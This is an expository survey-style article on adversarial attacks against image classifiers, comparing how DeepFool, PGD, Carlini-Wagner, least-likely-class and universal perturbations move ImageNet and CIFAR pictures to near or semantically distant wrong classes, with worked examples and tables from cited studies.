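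To get "airliner", the attacker has to make that class score higher than both dogs. The nearest boundary point is (0.18, 0, 0.71), where all three classes tie. It is 2.953 away, compared with 2.946 for the tie with the husky alone, so the malamute adds very little to the distance. It adds more when the attacker has a budget for each value, as in most of the attacks described so far. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that the formula then uses the sum of the absolute weight differences instead of their L2 length. By this measure, reaching the malamute takes a budget of 0.5 and tying airliner with the husky takes 2.08, but beating both dogs takes 2.4.

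In the example, a single step can also miss its target even though the logits are linear. The signs of the targeted direction are minus, minus and plus, so the one-step attack lowers the first two values and raises the third, all by the full budget. The model classifies the result as "malamute" for every budget between 0.5 and 2.875. An iterative attack does better because it recomputes the gradient. When the second value falls below zero, the malamute becomes more probable than the husky, and the sign for that value reverses. The value then stays near zero while the other two keep moving, and the attack reaches "airliner" with a budget just above the minimum of 2.4.

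Real networks show the same gap between single-step and iterative attacks, though the example explains only part of it. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 ImageNet networks in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* and found that the single-step attack on a random target succeeded less than 3% of the time in every setting. Ten iterations gave a very good success rate on all the networks. But larger budgets made the single-step attack less successful, whereas in the example, which leaves out the curvature of real networks' logits, a large enough budget always reaches the airliner.

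In the example, the untargeted gradient has the same three signs as the targeted direction. Because both attacks use only the signs, their first steps are identical. The dogs have equal weights on the first and third values, so the airliner's tiny contribution determines the signs there. Such exact ties should be rare in a real network, where the most likely rivals would determine most of the signs.

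### How DeepFool finds the nearest class

DeepFool applies the linear formula to networks that aren't linear by treating them as linear for one step at a time:

1. Compute the logits at the current picture and their gradients with respect to the pixels.
2. For each wrong class, divide its gap to the original class by the length of the difference between their gradients.
3. Move the picture to the estimated boundary of the class with the smallest result.
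4. If the label hasn't changed, return to step 1 with the new picture.

In a linear classifier, the inputs that receive one label form a region with flat faces, each shared with another class, and DeepFool moves the input straight to the nearest face. In a neural network the faces curve, so DeepFool can only estimate where the nearest one is, and the nearest class can change from one step to the next. The perturbed image may also land exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across.

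Mopuri and colleagues measured DeepFool's errors and found that it usually ends in the runner-up class. On GoogLeNet, its perturbations averaged 0.19% of the picture's L2 length, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method at the smallest budget that fooled the network on 90% of the pictures.

DeepFool's distances overstate how far away the boundary is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described the method as greedy and did not guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation, though they believed it came close. Carlini and Wagner later found much smaller perturbations. On their CIFAR-10 network, the average L2 distance was 0.85 for DeepFool and 0.17 for their own attack. On Inception v3, the averages were 0.91 and 0.32.

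The nearest class need not be the runner-up, because the formula also includes the speed. Melamed and colleagues used this to improve on AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks that Croce and Hein assembled for testing defences. AutoAttack's targeted attacks aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. Melamed and colleagues took the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, divided each class's gap by its speed, and attacked the nine classes with the smallest results. They succeeded on some ImageNet pictures where AutoAttack had failed, including with classes that the network had ranked 18th and 52nd.

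Those pictures were exceptions. On five ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks, the new ordering lowered robust accuracy by only 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points, so the classes with the highest logits nearly always include one close enough for the attack to reach. Melamed and colleagues also tried scoring all 1,000 classes instead of the top 100 on one network, and its robust accuracy did not change. A very improbable class therefore seems unlikely to be the easiest to reach.

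A class can also be near in the network's geometry without being similar in meaning. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) notes that the wrong classes its attacks reached on CIFAR-10 may not be semantically adjacent to the original classes. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so many images have no closely related class to be mistaken for.

### How far the linear picture holds

This reasoning depends on the logits changing fairly steadily between a picture and its altered version. Carlini and Wagner checked this on 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits and 1,000 from CIFAR-10. They moved in a straight line from each original to its adversarial version and found that the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Melamed and colleagues tested linear approximations of two attack-resistant networks and found that the predicted logits were close to the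 real ones. The approximation was less accurate for a picture that was hard to attack, and they suspected that such pictures lie where the network is less linear.

Both checks have limits. Carlini and Wagner looked only at paths that led to a successful attack, and Melamed and colleagues used networks trained for robustness, which may be smoother than ordinary ones.

Where the network is not linear, a weaker form of the formula still holds. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the fixed speed with the highest speed at which the gap changes anywhere within a chosen radius of the picture. Dividing the gap by that speed gives a distance below which no attack can reach the target, provided the distance is within the radius. In the same way, someone who never exceeds 100 kilometres an hour needs at least two hours to cover 200 kilometres.

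Nobody can check the rate at every point around a picture, so Weng and colleagues sampled 512,000 points per target and estimated the maximum statistically. They call the result the CLEVER score. On Inception v3, the average L2 score was 0.234 for the runner-up class, 0.466 for a random class and 0.524 for the least-likely class. Because the score is an estimate, it can be too high. For 25% of the pictures on that network, an attack aimed at the least-likely class succeeded with a change smaller than the score.

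### The distances on real networks

Carlini and Wagner defined three cases for a targeted attack. In the best case, the attacker tries every wrong class and keeps the one that needs the smallest change. In the average case the target is random, and in the worst case the attacker keeps the class that needs the largest change. The best case solves the same problem as an ideal untargeted attack, which is to find the smallest change that produces any wrong label. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) similarly says that when the goal is the smallest perturbation, a targeted run can guide the search, and any wrong label it produces still counts. An attack that aims for "airliner" and ends at "malamute" would therefore succeed.

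The table gives average L2 distances on the 0–1 scale for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which Weng and colleagues also ran on 100 ImageNet pictures. The distances are best compared within a row because the networks use input pictures of different sizes.

| Network | Source | Easiest or runner-up class | Random class | Hardest or least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | Carlini and Wagner | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
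| Inception v3 | Carlini and Wagner | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| Inception v3 | Weng and colleagues | 0.287 | 0.595 | 0.628 |
| ResNet-50 | Weng and colleagues | 0.212 | 0.647 | 0.767 |
| MobileNet | Weng and colleagues | 0.190 | 0.603 | 0.837 |

The linear account predicts this order. On CIFAR-10, the hardest of the nine wrong classes to reach is three times as far away as the easiest. The true ratio may be somewhat smaller, because the network was only about 80% accurate and an image it already misclassifies needs no change in the best case. Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem on ImageNet by using only images the network had classified correctly.

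The two rows for Inception v3 agree fairly well on the easiest class but not on the last column. In Carlini and Wagner's results, the distance in that column is 2.3 times the distance for a random class, while in Weng and colleagues' results the two distances differ by only 6%. This may be because the column measures different things in the two papers. Carlini and Wagner label theirs "least likely", but they also write that they approximated the worst case on ImageNet by trying 100 random targets. If the column shows the hardest of those 100, its distance should be well above the average. The same doubt would then apply to their other least-likely results, including the 98% success rate of the iterative sign method. The two teams also used different samples of pictures, and perhaps different trained versions of the network.

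### Why the least-likely class need not be the hardest

The least likely class can be easier to reach than a more likely one, because the network ranks classes by logit, and the logit determines the gap but not the speed at which it closes. Suppose the three-class example had a fourth class, "teapot", with weights (−1, 0, 0). It would score −3, making it about 20 times as probable as the airliner. Its gap of 9.5 closes at a speed of only 3.16, so it is 3.00 away from a tie with the husky, compared with 2.95 for the airliner. To beat every other class, the input must move 3.04 for the teapot and 2.95 for the airliner.

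Weng and colleagues' figures for Inception v3 fit this, since they show only a small difference between least-likely and random targets. If the lowest logit reliably marked the most distant class, a random target should be clearly easier on average. Their iterative sign attack even needed a slightly smaller average change for the least-likely class than for a random one (0.011 against 0.012), but this means little, because 0.01 was the smallest limit they tried and most of the pictures apparently needed no more. On ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the least-likely class was 19% and 39% further away than a random one, so it is usually a hard target, even if it isn't always the hardest.

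Some classes are hard to reach from almost any other class. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) compared every pair of original and target classes for handwritten digits. As a target, the digit 1 needed the largest changes and had the lowest success rate. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) accordingly defines separate measures for one pair of classes, for one target averaged over all original classes, and for all pairs together.

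### Why remote classes are still within reach

The least-likely class looks more remote in probabilities than in logits. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports that DenseNet-121, another ImageNet network, gave the top class an average probability of 0.8 over 100 pictures, the runner-up 0.08 and the least-likely class 0.0000000174. The runner-up is more than four million times as probable as the least-likely class. But a logit gap is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so these averages imply a gap of roughly 2.3 between the top class and the runner-up, and roughly 17.6 between the top class and the least-likely class. The second gap is less than eight times the first. The paper's attack reached the runner-up every time and the least-likely class 97% of the time.

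The distances Weng and colleagues reported differ by even less. On their three networks, the least-likely class was between 2.2 and 4.4 times as far away as the runner-up. The comparison is rough because the networks are different, but it suggests that the gap to a remote class also closes faster, as it does for the airliner.

In a linear classifier, the gap between two logits is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so Goodfellow and colleagues' argument applies to it too, and small changes to many pixel values can add up to close a large gap. With the weights from the earlier example, changing each value by one unit closes a gap of about 150, far more than the 17.6 above. Reaching the target class in a real network takes larger changes because the network is nonlinear and the target's logit has to exceed every other class's.

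Even so, the changes are small. An Inception v3 input has 268,203 values, so Carlini and Wagner's largest average L2 distance, 2.22, comes to about 1.1 units per value on the 0–255 scale if spread evenly. A budget of 16 units per value would allow an L2 distance of up to 32, so a least-likely-class attack can succeed within the same budget as an untargeted one, even though its target is several times as far away.

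The extra difficulty of reaching a remote class also depends on how the attacker measures the change to the image. From the easiest to the hardest column in Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet results, the largest change to any value rises from 0.004 to 0.01, a factor of 2.5, while the L2 distance rises about sevenfold. The number of altered pixels rises more than a hundredfold, from 48 to 5,200, although 5,200 is under 6% of the picture. Attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, including most of those on ImageNet, therefore use the measure by which remote targets require the smallest relative increase.

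Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could give an ImageNet picture any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes a value by one unit. Their averages don't support this for every target. One unit is a change of about 0.004, but the average change was 0.006 (1.5 units) for a random target and 0.01 (2.6 units) for the hardest targets, so at least some of the pictures must have needed changes to more than the lowest bit.

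## Which classes untargeted attacks produce

The geometry of a classifier suggests that an untargeted attack will usually end in a class to which the network already gave some probability. On ImageNet, that class is often related to the true one. Researchers have tested this by examining which wrong labels attacks produce, as well as how many. This requires a measure of how close two classes are, and the common measures don't always agree.

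### Measuring how close a wrong label is

The simplest measure is the wrong class's rank when the classes are sorted from most to least probable on the unaltered picture. The runner-up class has rank 2, and on ImageNet the least-likely class has rank 1,000. Rank requires no knowledge of what the classes mean, but it depends on the network and the picture, so the same wrong class can have rank 2 for one photograph and rank 300 for another.

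Another measure is whether the true class and the wrong one belong to the same WordNet group. Ozbulak and colleagues used groups such as "canine", "bird" and "motor vehicle". The result depends on how broad the groups are. If a husky is labelled as a tabby cat, both classes are in the group "mammal", but only the husky is in "canine".

Wu–Palmer similarity is a graded score. If $c$ is the most specific ancestor that classes $a$ and $b$ share in WordNet, then

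$$\text{WUP}(a,b) = \frac{2 \cdot \text{depth}(c)}{\text{depth}(a) + \text{depth}(b)}$$

where depth is the number of levels from the top of the hierarchy. Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, list the full paths of some ImageNet classes, counting the top entry, "entity", as level 1. "Golden retriever" is at level 18 and "garbage truck" at level 12. Their last shared ancestor is "whole", at level 4, so their similarity is 2 × 4 / (18 + 12) = 0.27. Two breeds of retriever that are both at level 18 share the ancestor "retriever" at level 17 and score 34/36, or 0.94. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) uses this score as its reference for the most and least similar classes.

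WordNet has many levels for dogs, which raises their scores. A golden retriever and any dog no deeper than it in the hierarchy share at least the ancestor "dog", at level 14, so they score at least 28/36, or 0.78. An equally deep carnivore from outside the canine family would score 0.67 against the golden retriever.

The last measure comes from the network itself. Its final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, which are the numbers that the earlier layers extract from the picture. The weights for a class therefore act as a template for it, and the cosine of the angle between two templates measures how similar they are:

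$$\text{Vis}(i,j) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|}$$

The cosine is 1 for templates that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for opposed ones. In the earlier three-class example, it is 0.6 between husky and malamute, and −0.8 between husky and airliner.

Mopuri and colleagues call this visual similarity, because the network learned its templates from pictures alone. On GoogLeNet, 95% of the class pairs had a cosine below 0.1. The values differ between networks, but only slightly across the four that Mopuri and colleagues compared. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) combines the class weights of ten ImageNet classifiers into a single scale of distance. The ten include both convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer design that processes a picture as a sequence of patches.

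This measure is not independent of the errors it is supposed to explain. Classes with similar weights receive similar logits from the same features, so a class with a high cosine is likely to rank near the top before any attack. Errors that go to such classes confirm that the errors follow the geometry of the weights, but they don't show that people would find the two classes alike.

### Where WordNet and the pictures disagree

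WordNet sorts words by meaning, so it can place things that look very different close together. *Combinaison d'information visuelle, conceptuelle, et contextuelle pour la construction automatique de hierarchies* (2013), a French paper on organising image labels, points out that "whale" is 7 nodes from "human" and 11 from "shark". These distances make biological sense, since whales and humans are both mammals, but they are a poor guide to which classes a classifier will confuse.

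*BREEDS* (2020), a set of tests built from ImageNet, lists more problems with WordNet. WordNet groups "umbrella" and "roof" together as "coverings" because of their function. Its branch for dogs is 25 times as large as its branch for cats, so depth doesn't reliably show how specific a class is. Some entries also have several parents. *BREEDS* rebuilt the hierarchy by hand according to appearance, then asked crowd workers to sort pictures into two unnamed groups. The workers were more accurate with groups from the new hierarchy than with groups an earlier project had taken directly from WordNet.

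WordNet similarity still partly reflects visual similarity. Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, compared five WordNet-based measures of similarity with five visual ones on every pair of classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. They found a link between the two kinds of similarity that went beyond the fact that different classes look different. Exceptions included orchids and sunflowers, which are both flowers but look little alike.

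The WordNet measures ranked the pairs in nearly the same order, with an average correlation of 0.89, as expected since they all use the same hierarchy. The visual measures, which ranged from pixel differences to the confusions of trained networks, agreed much less, with an average correlation of 0.17. When WordNet disagrees with a visual measure, the visual measure may therefore be the wrong one.

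Attacks can reveal such disagreements. Mopuri and colleagues describe how DeepFool, which moves a picture across the nearest class boundary, made GoogLeNet confuse brain coral with jackfruit. The two classes have a Wu–Palmer score of 0.46 but similar surface patterns. For this pair and another like it, the cosines were 0.17 and 0.23, well above the 95th percentile for all pairs. In both cases, the wrong class already ranked second before the attack.

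Two classes can also be similar to a classifier because their photographs share backgrounds or objects. GoogLeNet has fairly similar templates for "yurt" and "alp", perhaps because photographs of both often show sky and open landscape, and for "eggnog" and "mixing bowl", because eggnog usually comes in a bowl. Filus and colleagues found that another network had similar templates for "coral reef" and "rock beauty", a fish that lives on reefs.

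### Seven attacks on four networks

Mopuri and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of attacks by the labels they produce. They attacked four networks (CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) using 10,000 ImageNet validation pictures that the networks had classified correctly. Five of the seven attacks compute a separate perturbation for each picture: FGSM, PGD, the iterative least-likely-class attack, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The other two, UAP and GD-UAP, are universal attacks, which add one fixed perturbation to every picture. The perturbation budget was 10, except for DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimise the size of the change instead of working within a limit.

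Mopuri and colleagues' first metric, FR@K, is the share of pictures for which the original label drops out of the network's top K classes. At K = 1 it equals the ordinary fooling rate. They measured it for values of K up to 100 and summarised each curve by the area under it. A larger area means the attack pushed the original label further down the ranking.

| Network | PGD | Iterative least-likely | FGSM | GD-UAP | UAP | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
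|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| VGG-19 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

DeepFool never pushed the original label below third place on any of the 10,000 pictures, and it almost always just swapped the top two classes. The Carlini–Wagner attack did the same in the version that Mopuri and colleagues used. Both attacks look for the smallest change that alters the prediction, so they stop just past the decision boundary. However, the Carlini–Wagner result depends on the attack's settings. A higher learning rate improved its scores on all the metrics but also distorted the pictures more.

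PGD pushed the original label down further than the least-likely-class attack did on all four networks. PGD directly lowers the true class's probability, whereas the least-likely-class attack mainly raises its target's. Once the target has nearly all the probability, the gradient of the least-likely-class loss becomes small, regardless of where the true class ranks. In the 2016 experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, the untargeted attack left the true class in the top five far more often than the least-likely-class attack did. The opposite result here is further evidence that their untargeted attack was unusually weak.

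The second metric, QI-Wup, measures how often the new label is far from the original in meaning. A picture counts as 1 if the Wu–Palmer similarity between the two labels is below 0.7, and as 0 otherwise. Mopuri and colleagues chose 0.7 because about 95% of all class pairs score lower, so an attack that assigned labels at random would score roughly 0.95. A golden retriever relabelled as another dog no deeper in WordNet counts as 0, because the two labels have a similarity of at least 0.78. A picture that keeps its label also counts as 0, so the score depends on both how often an attack succeeds and how severe its errors are.

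Among the attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each picture, the least-likely-class attack caused the most semantic confusion, and DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack generally caused the least. This order is expected because the least likely class is usually dissimilar to the original class, while the second most likely is usually similar to it. FGSM and PGD also caused a good deal of confusion, though neither targets a distant class. An untargeted attack usually reaches a similar class first. DeepFool stops at that first boundary, but FGSM and PGD use the rest of their perturbation budget, which can move the picture into a more distant class.

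Untargeted attacks can give the same image different labels. DeepFool made GoogLeNet classify a picture of a mixing bowl as "eggnog", while other attacks on the picture produced labels such as "thimble", "wool" and "viaduct".

Mopuri and colleagues repeated the measurement with the cosine between class templates, counting a flip if the cosine was below 0.1. This changed the ranking of the networks but left the attacks in a broadly similar order. ResNet-152 had the least semantic confusion of the four networks but the most visual confusion, so a network can look robust to severe errors by one measure and fragile by the other. The threshold of 0.1 came from GoogLeNet's similarities, which may explain part of the difference.

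A separate test on GoogLeNet used 800 pictures from 117 dog breeds. Attacks that compute a perturbation for each picture made the model label a large share of the dogs as other breeds, and even universal perturbations did so fairly often. Mopuri and colleagues write that PGD and similar attacks achieve "significant fooling (> 85%)" by confusing fine-grained classes that make up only about 12% of the dataset. It isn't clear whether the 85% refers to the dogs or to the overall fooling rate.

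The dog results are compatible with PGD's high semantic confusion overall. Each dog breed has more than a hundred closely related classes, so an attack that pushes an image out of one breed can easily push it into another. The same attack moves an image of a mixing bowl to an unrelated class because few classes are similar to mixing bowls.

### Universal perturbations and their dominant classes

Universal perturbations are the main exception to the tendency towards similar classes. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced them with an algorithm that goes through a set of pictures one at a time. If the perturbation doesn't fool the network on a picture, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition that does, adds it, and brings the total back within the budget. With a budget of 10, the perturbations changed the labels of 78%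 to 94% of the validation pictures across six networks.

Each addition takes one picture across its nearest boundary, which would normally produce a mild error, but the sum of the additions sends pictures from many classes to the same few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed this for GoogLeNet by drawing an arrow from each class to the label that most of its pictures received. The arrows formed separate clusters, and in each cluster nearly all the arrows led to a single class. The researchers called these classes dominant labels. The algorithm had not chosen them in advance.

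When Mopuri and colleagues added a universal perturbation to all 50,000 validation pictures, GoogLeNet assigned them labels from only 17% of the classes. Universal perturbations also caused more semantic confusion than the other attacks, since a small set of classes can't include one closely related to every picture's true class.

The concentration can be much stronger. *FG-UAP* (2022) describes a universal attack designed to make the features of different pictures more similar. On nine networks, the most common label accounted for 35% to 93% of the perturbed pictures, whereas each class makes up 0.1% of the balanced validation set. On GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, that label was "brain coral". The effect isn't limited to convolutional networks, since the most common label's share was 64% to 79% on three vision transformers.

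Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which would make them easy to reach from many starting points. The targeted experiments in *FG-UAP* fit this idea, although they don't measure the size of the regions directly. On VGG-16, a universal perturbation aimed at brain coral succeeded on 94% of the pictures, while perturbations aimed at ten other classes succeeded on 73% to 84%, so brain coral was a somewhat easier target.

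The directions of the boundaries also matter. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the smallest perturbation for each of many pictures and found that most lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random perturbation made from the 100 most important of these directions fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of new pictures, while an unrestricted random perturbation of the same length fooled it on 10%. When an algorithm adds up perturbations for thousands of pictures, the components many share presumably accumulate, while those specific to one picture and its neighbouring classes tend to cancel out.

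*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) reports that networks reach high confidence in the target class at an earlier layer when a picture carries a targeted universal perturbation. It attributes this to features in the perturbation that overwhelm those of the picture. If so, the picture's original class has little influence on the wrong label.

Similarity between classes still has some effect. A smaller experiment, also called *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), graphed the label changes for VOC2012, a dataset with far fewer classes than ImageNet. A few labels dominated, but the graph-drawing program also placed related classes such as cat and dog together, because the perturbation often changed one label to the other.

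### Errors on a second network

Ozbulak and colleagues studied how networks label adversarial pictures made using a different network. They took 19,025 validation pictures that seven networks (five convolutional networks and two vision transformers) had all classified correctly. They attacked one network at a time with PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack and collected 289,244 cases in which the altered picture also fooled another network.

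In 59.6% of these cases, the wrong label was among the second network's top three classes for the unaltered picture, and in 71.1% it was among the top five. The paper also gives a top-five count of 215,717, but that would be 74.6% of the total. The count is probably a misprint for 205,717, which is 71.1% and is consistent with the separate top-five rates for the two attacks, 71.5% and 70.5%.

Ozbulak and colleagues then checked how often the wrong label stayed in the same WordNet group. The table shows some of their results next to the chance that a wrong class picked at random would belong to the group.

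| Group of the original picture | Classes | Random wrong class in group | Wrong label in group | Wrong label in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 12.9% | 84.6% | 75.7% |
| Bird | 59 | 5.8% | 71.4% | 71.3% |
| Feline | 13 | 1.2% | 51.3% | 75.9% |
| Motor vehicle | 22 | 2.1% | 47.2% | 79.3% |
| Garment | 24 | 2.3% | 23.4% | 70.7% |
| Protective covering | 27 | 2.6% | 12.7% | 75.7% |
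| Mechanism | 12 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 63.8% |

Canines make up 13% of the classes and birds 5.9%. Errors on canine images stay within their group most often, partly because the group is large. Compared with chance, errors stay within the group about 7 times as often for canines, 12 times for birds and 43 times for felines.

Errors stayed within the two top-level groups at nearly the same rate, 90.0% for living things and 89.3% for artifacts. Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that living things have much higher rates than artifacts, which is true of many of the smaller groups but not of these two.

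The last two rows of the table suggest that the low rates among artifacts are partly due to how WordNet groups classes. Pictures of protective coverings received a label from the second network's top five as often as pictures of canines did, 75.7% of the time, but only 12.7% of their labels belonged to the same group. The attack evidently led to classes that the network already ranked highly, though most of them are in other WordNet groups. BREEDS describes this problem, which arises because "protective covering" and "mechanism" are groups based on function.

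How the attacks chose their targets also affects how to interpret these results. The adversarial pictures came from *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021). The attacks on the first network were targeted: each aimed at a random wrong class and, if it failed, tried another, up to five times. The errors are "untargeted" only in the sense that any wrong label from the second network counted as an error.

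A random target would be another canine only about one time in eight, so the targets can't explain why 84.6% of the canine errors stayed in the group. This makes the result more impressive, because the perturbations were not following a gradient towards similar classes on the first network. However, at each step of an attack, the researchers checked whether the picture fooled any of the other six networks, and they kept the smallest perturbation that did. This probably kept more errors in the group, because a picture that has only just fooled a network is likely to have crossed its nearest boundary, usually into a similar class. Running every attack to its full budget might have produced more errors in dissimilar classes.

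PGD also had a large budget, with changes of up to 38 allowed per pixel value, more than twice the 16 that Kurakin and colleagues used as their upper limit in most experiments. About half the pictures (9,615 of 19,025) were fragile even without an attack, because ordinary noise or a change of contrast within the same limit could make at least one of the seven networks misclassify each one. These fragile pictures also transferred much better, so they contribute more than their share of the 289,244 cases.

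Canine pictures also produced more than their share of cases, about 21 per picture compared with 15 for the whole set. Bird pictures produced fewer than 12 each, even though birds also have dozens of similar classes, so having many similar classes doesn't by itself make a picture easy to fool.

### Ordinary mistakes and vulnerable classes

Networks also confuse similar classes without an attack. In *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?*, Wen, Lekkala and colleagues (2022) sorted 253 ImageNet classes into ten superclasses such as dog, bird, fruit and truck. A network trained to name the superclass was right 96.5% of the time, compared with 71.2% for a network with the same architecture trained to name the exact class.

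These figures allow a rough comparison with the attacks. For dogs, the first network assigned 2.3% of the pictures to the wrong superclass, while the second assigned 36.4% to the wrong class. If the two networks made similar mistakes, about 94% of the errors on dogs ended in another breed. The same calculation gives about 81% for birds. The rates under attack are somewhat lower, at 84.6% for canines and 71.4% for birds. Attacks may lead to remote classes slightly more often, but the comparison makes ordinary errors look less remote than they otherwise would, because Wen and colleagues left out 747 classes that a network could have chosen.

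Whether an error counts as mild also depends on where the boundaries between superclasses are drawn. The first network labelled 17.7% of the trucks as cars, and these would be mild errors if all motor vehicles were in one superclass.

Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, grouped the 1,000 classes differently, putting together those that an untrained person could reasonably confuse. This gave 161 superclasses. They then took the mistakes of 962 networks, set aside answers marked wrong only because of overlapping classes or missing labels, and sorted the rest. Confusion within a superclass accounted for up to 88% of the remaining errors on living things and up to 50% on artifacts.

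The difference between living things and artifacts also appears when classes are grouped by appearance, so WordNet can't be its only cause. Group size may still explain some of it, since the superclasses of living things had 9.8 classes on average, compared with 5.3 for artifacts. Peychev and colleagues also found that artifacts were affected more by misleading context and by objects that have no class of their own in ImageNet.

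Filus and colleagues tried to predict a network's ordinary errors from its weights. They trained eight networks on Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes, and linked the classes with the most similar templates. They also linked the classes that each network most often confused, and measured how far the two sets of links overlapped. For each pair linked by template, they then found the nearest shared WordNet ancestor. These ancestors had an average depth of between 7.1 and 7.6, roughly the level of "animal", "chordate" or "wheeled vehicle". The average was about 8.5 for links made from WordNet itself.

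Networks with deeper averages made more errors that matched the similarities in their weights. The evidence is only suggestive, because it rests on eight networks whose averages differ by about half a level. Still, the method uses no adversarial pictures, which supports the idea that many untargeted attacks bring out confusions already in the network.

The pattern persists in networks trained to resist attacks. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021), Tian, Kuang and colleagues attacked such networks with PGD on six datasets. The confusions were roughly symmetrical, so if a network mistook many cats for dogs, it also mistook many dogs for cats. On STL-10, a ten-class dataset of animals and vehicles, the network mistook hardly any dogs for trucks. On pictures of house numbers, it often confused 6 with 8, which look alike but aren't especially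 related in meaning.

Some classes were also much easier to attack than others. On CIFAR-10, a network with standard adversarial training classified 52.1% of images correctly under PGD, but only 25.3% of cats compared with 71.6% of cars. Accuracy was above 63% for all four vehicle classes and below 60% for all six animal classes. On ImageNet, Tian and colleagues found differences of up to 80 percentage points among 12 randomly chosen classes.

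Universal attacks also fool the model far more often on some classes than on others. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), the average fooling rate on VGG-16 was 46%, but the rate was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37. A single fooling rate therefore doesn't show the large differences between the original classes or between the wrong labels.

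### Whether a near miss counts as a success

Ozbulak and colleagues regard many of the errors in their study as "plausible misclassifications" rather than successes for the attacker. Excluding attacks where the wrong label was already in the network's top five leaves about 84,000 of their 289,244 successes. Excluding attacks that change one canine class to another leaves only 15% of the canine cases. Like Mopuri and colleagues, they base their argument on the harm that different errors could do.

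Peychev and colleagues treat confusion within a superclass as a minor error, for a reason unrelated to attacks. Even trained people struggle to tell some ImageNet classes apart, and many labels in the training set are probably wrong as a result.

The opposing view is that any change of label under an imperceptible perturbation is a failure, which Mopuri and colleagues accept as far as robustness is concerned. Ozbulak and colleagues' selection of pictures supports this view, because all seven networks had classified every picture correctly and so could tell these breeds apart, at least in these photographs. A person who recognises a malamute doesn't start calling it a husky because of faint noise, so the change is a failure even though the wrong label is plausible. This argument is weaker for perturbations near the budget of 38, which people may well notice.

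Closeness in WordNet is also a poor measure of how harmful an error is. Two mushrooms can be neighbours in the hierarchy even though one is edible and the other poisonous, while confusing a coral with a jackfruit crosses almost the whole hierarchy and would rarely hurt anyone. Mopuri and colleagues partly address this by letting the user choose a similarity threshold to suit the application. But a single threshold treats equally similar pairs alike, so it can't count a dangerous confusion between two mushrooms and ignore a harmless one.

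*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses the distance between classes in defining which changes to a picture are safe. It considers three measures of that distance: the average pixel difference between training pictures, the path length in WordNet, and DreamSim, a model tuned to match human judgements of similarity. It finds pixel differences inadequate for comparing classes and notes that DreamSim may not reflect the WordNet hierarchy. None of the three directly measures how serious an error is. Someone who knows the application would have to rate that for each pair of classes.

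The two positions suit different purposes. Every flip should count when judging whether a classifier is stable, even a swap of two breeds. But the fooling rate on ImageNet is a misleading measure of how much damage an attack could do, because attacks with the same rate can produce very different labels. DeepFool and the least-likely-class attack can both fool a network on nearly every picture, but DeepFool usually swaps the top two classes, while the least-likely-class attack aims for the class the network ranks last. The dispute hardly arises for a successful least-likely-class attack, since few people would call "airliner" a plausible mistake for a husky. Studies of untargeted attacks should therefore report which labels the attacks produced as well as how many pictures changed label.

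## Attacks that choose the wrong class by its meaning

A successful least-likely-class attack usually causes a severe error, but the tester doesn't control which one. The target can differ between two networks, and even between two photographs of the same breed. In *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025), Filus and Cruz-Duarte object that background patterns, other objects in the picture or label noise may determine which class the network ranks last. If the attack succeeds more often on one network than on another, the first network may be weaker, or its targets may have been easier to reach.

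The varying target is more of a problem for benchmarks than for attackers, because an attacker who wants any severe error doesn't need the target to stay the same.

### A fixed table of targets

The alternative is to choose the target from the true class alone. For each class $y$, the tester finds the most similar and the least similar wrong class once:

$$c^{+} = \arg\max_{c \neq y} \, \text{sim}(y,c), \qquad c^{-} = \arg\min_{c \neq y} \, \text{sim}(y,c)$$

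The tester stores both in a table and uses them for every picture of that class on every network. Carlini and Wagner instead found their easiest and hardest targets by running attacks on each picture.

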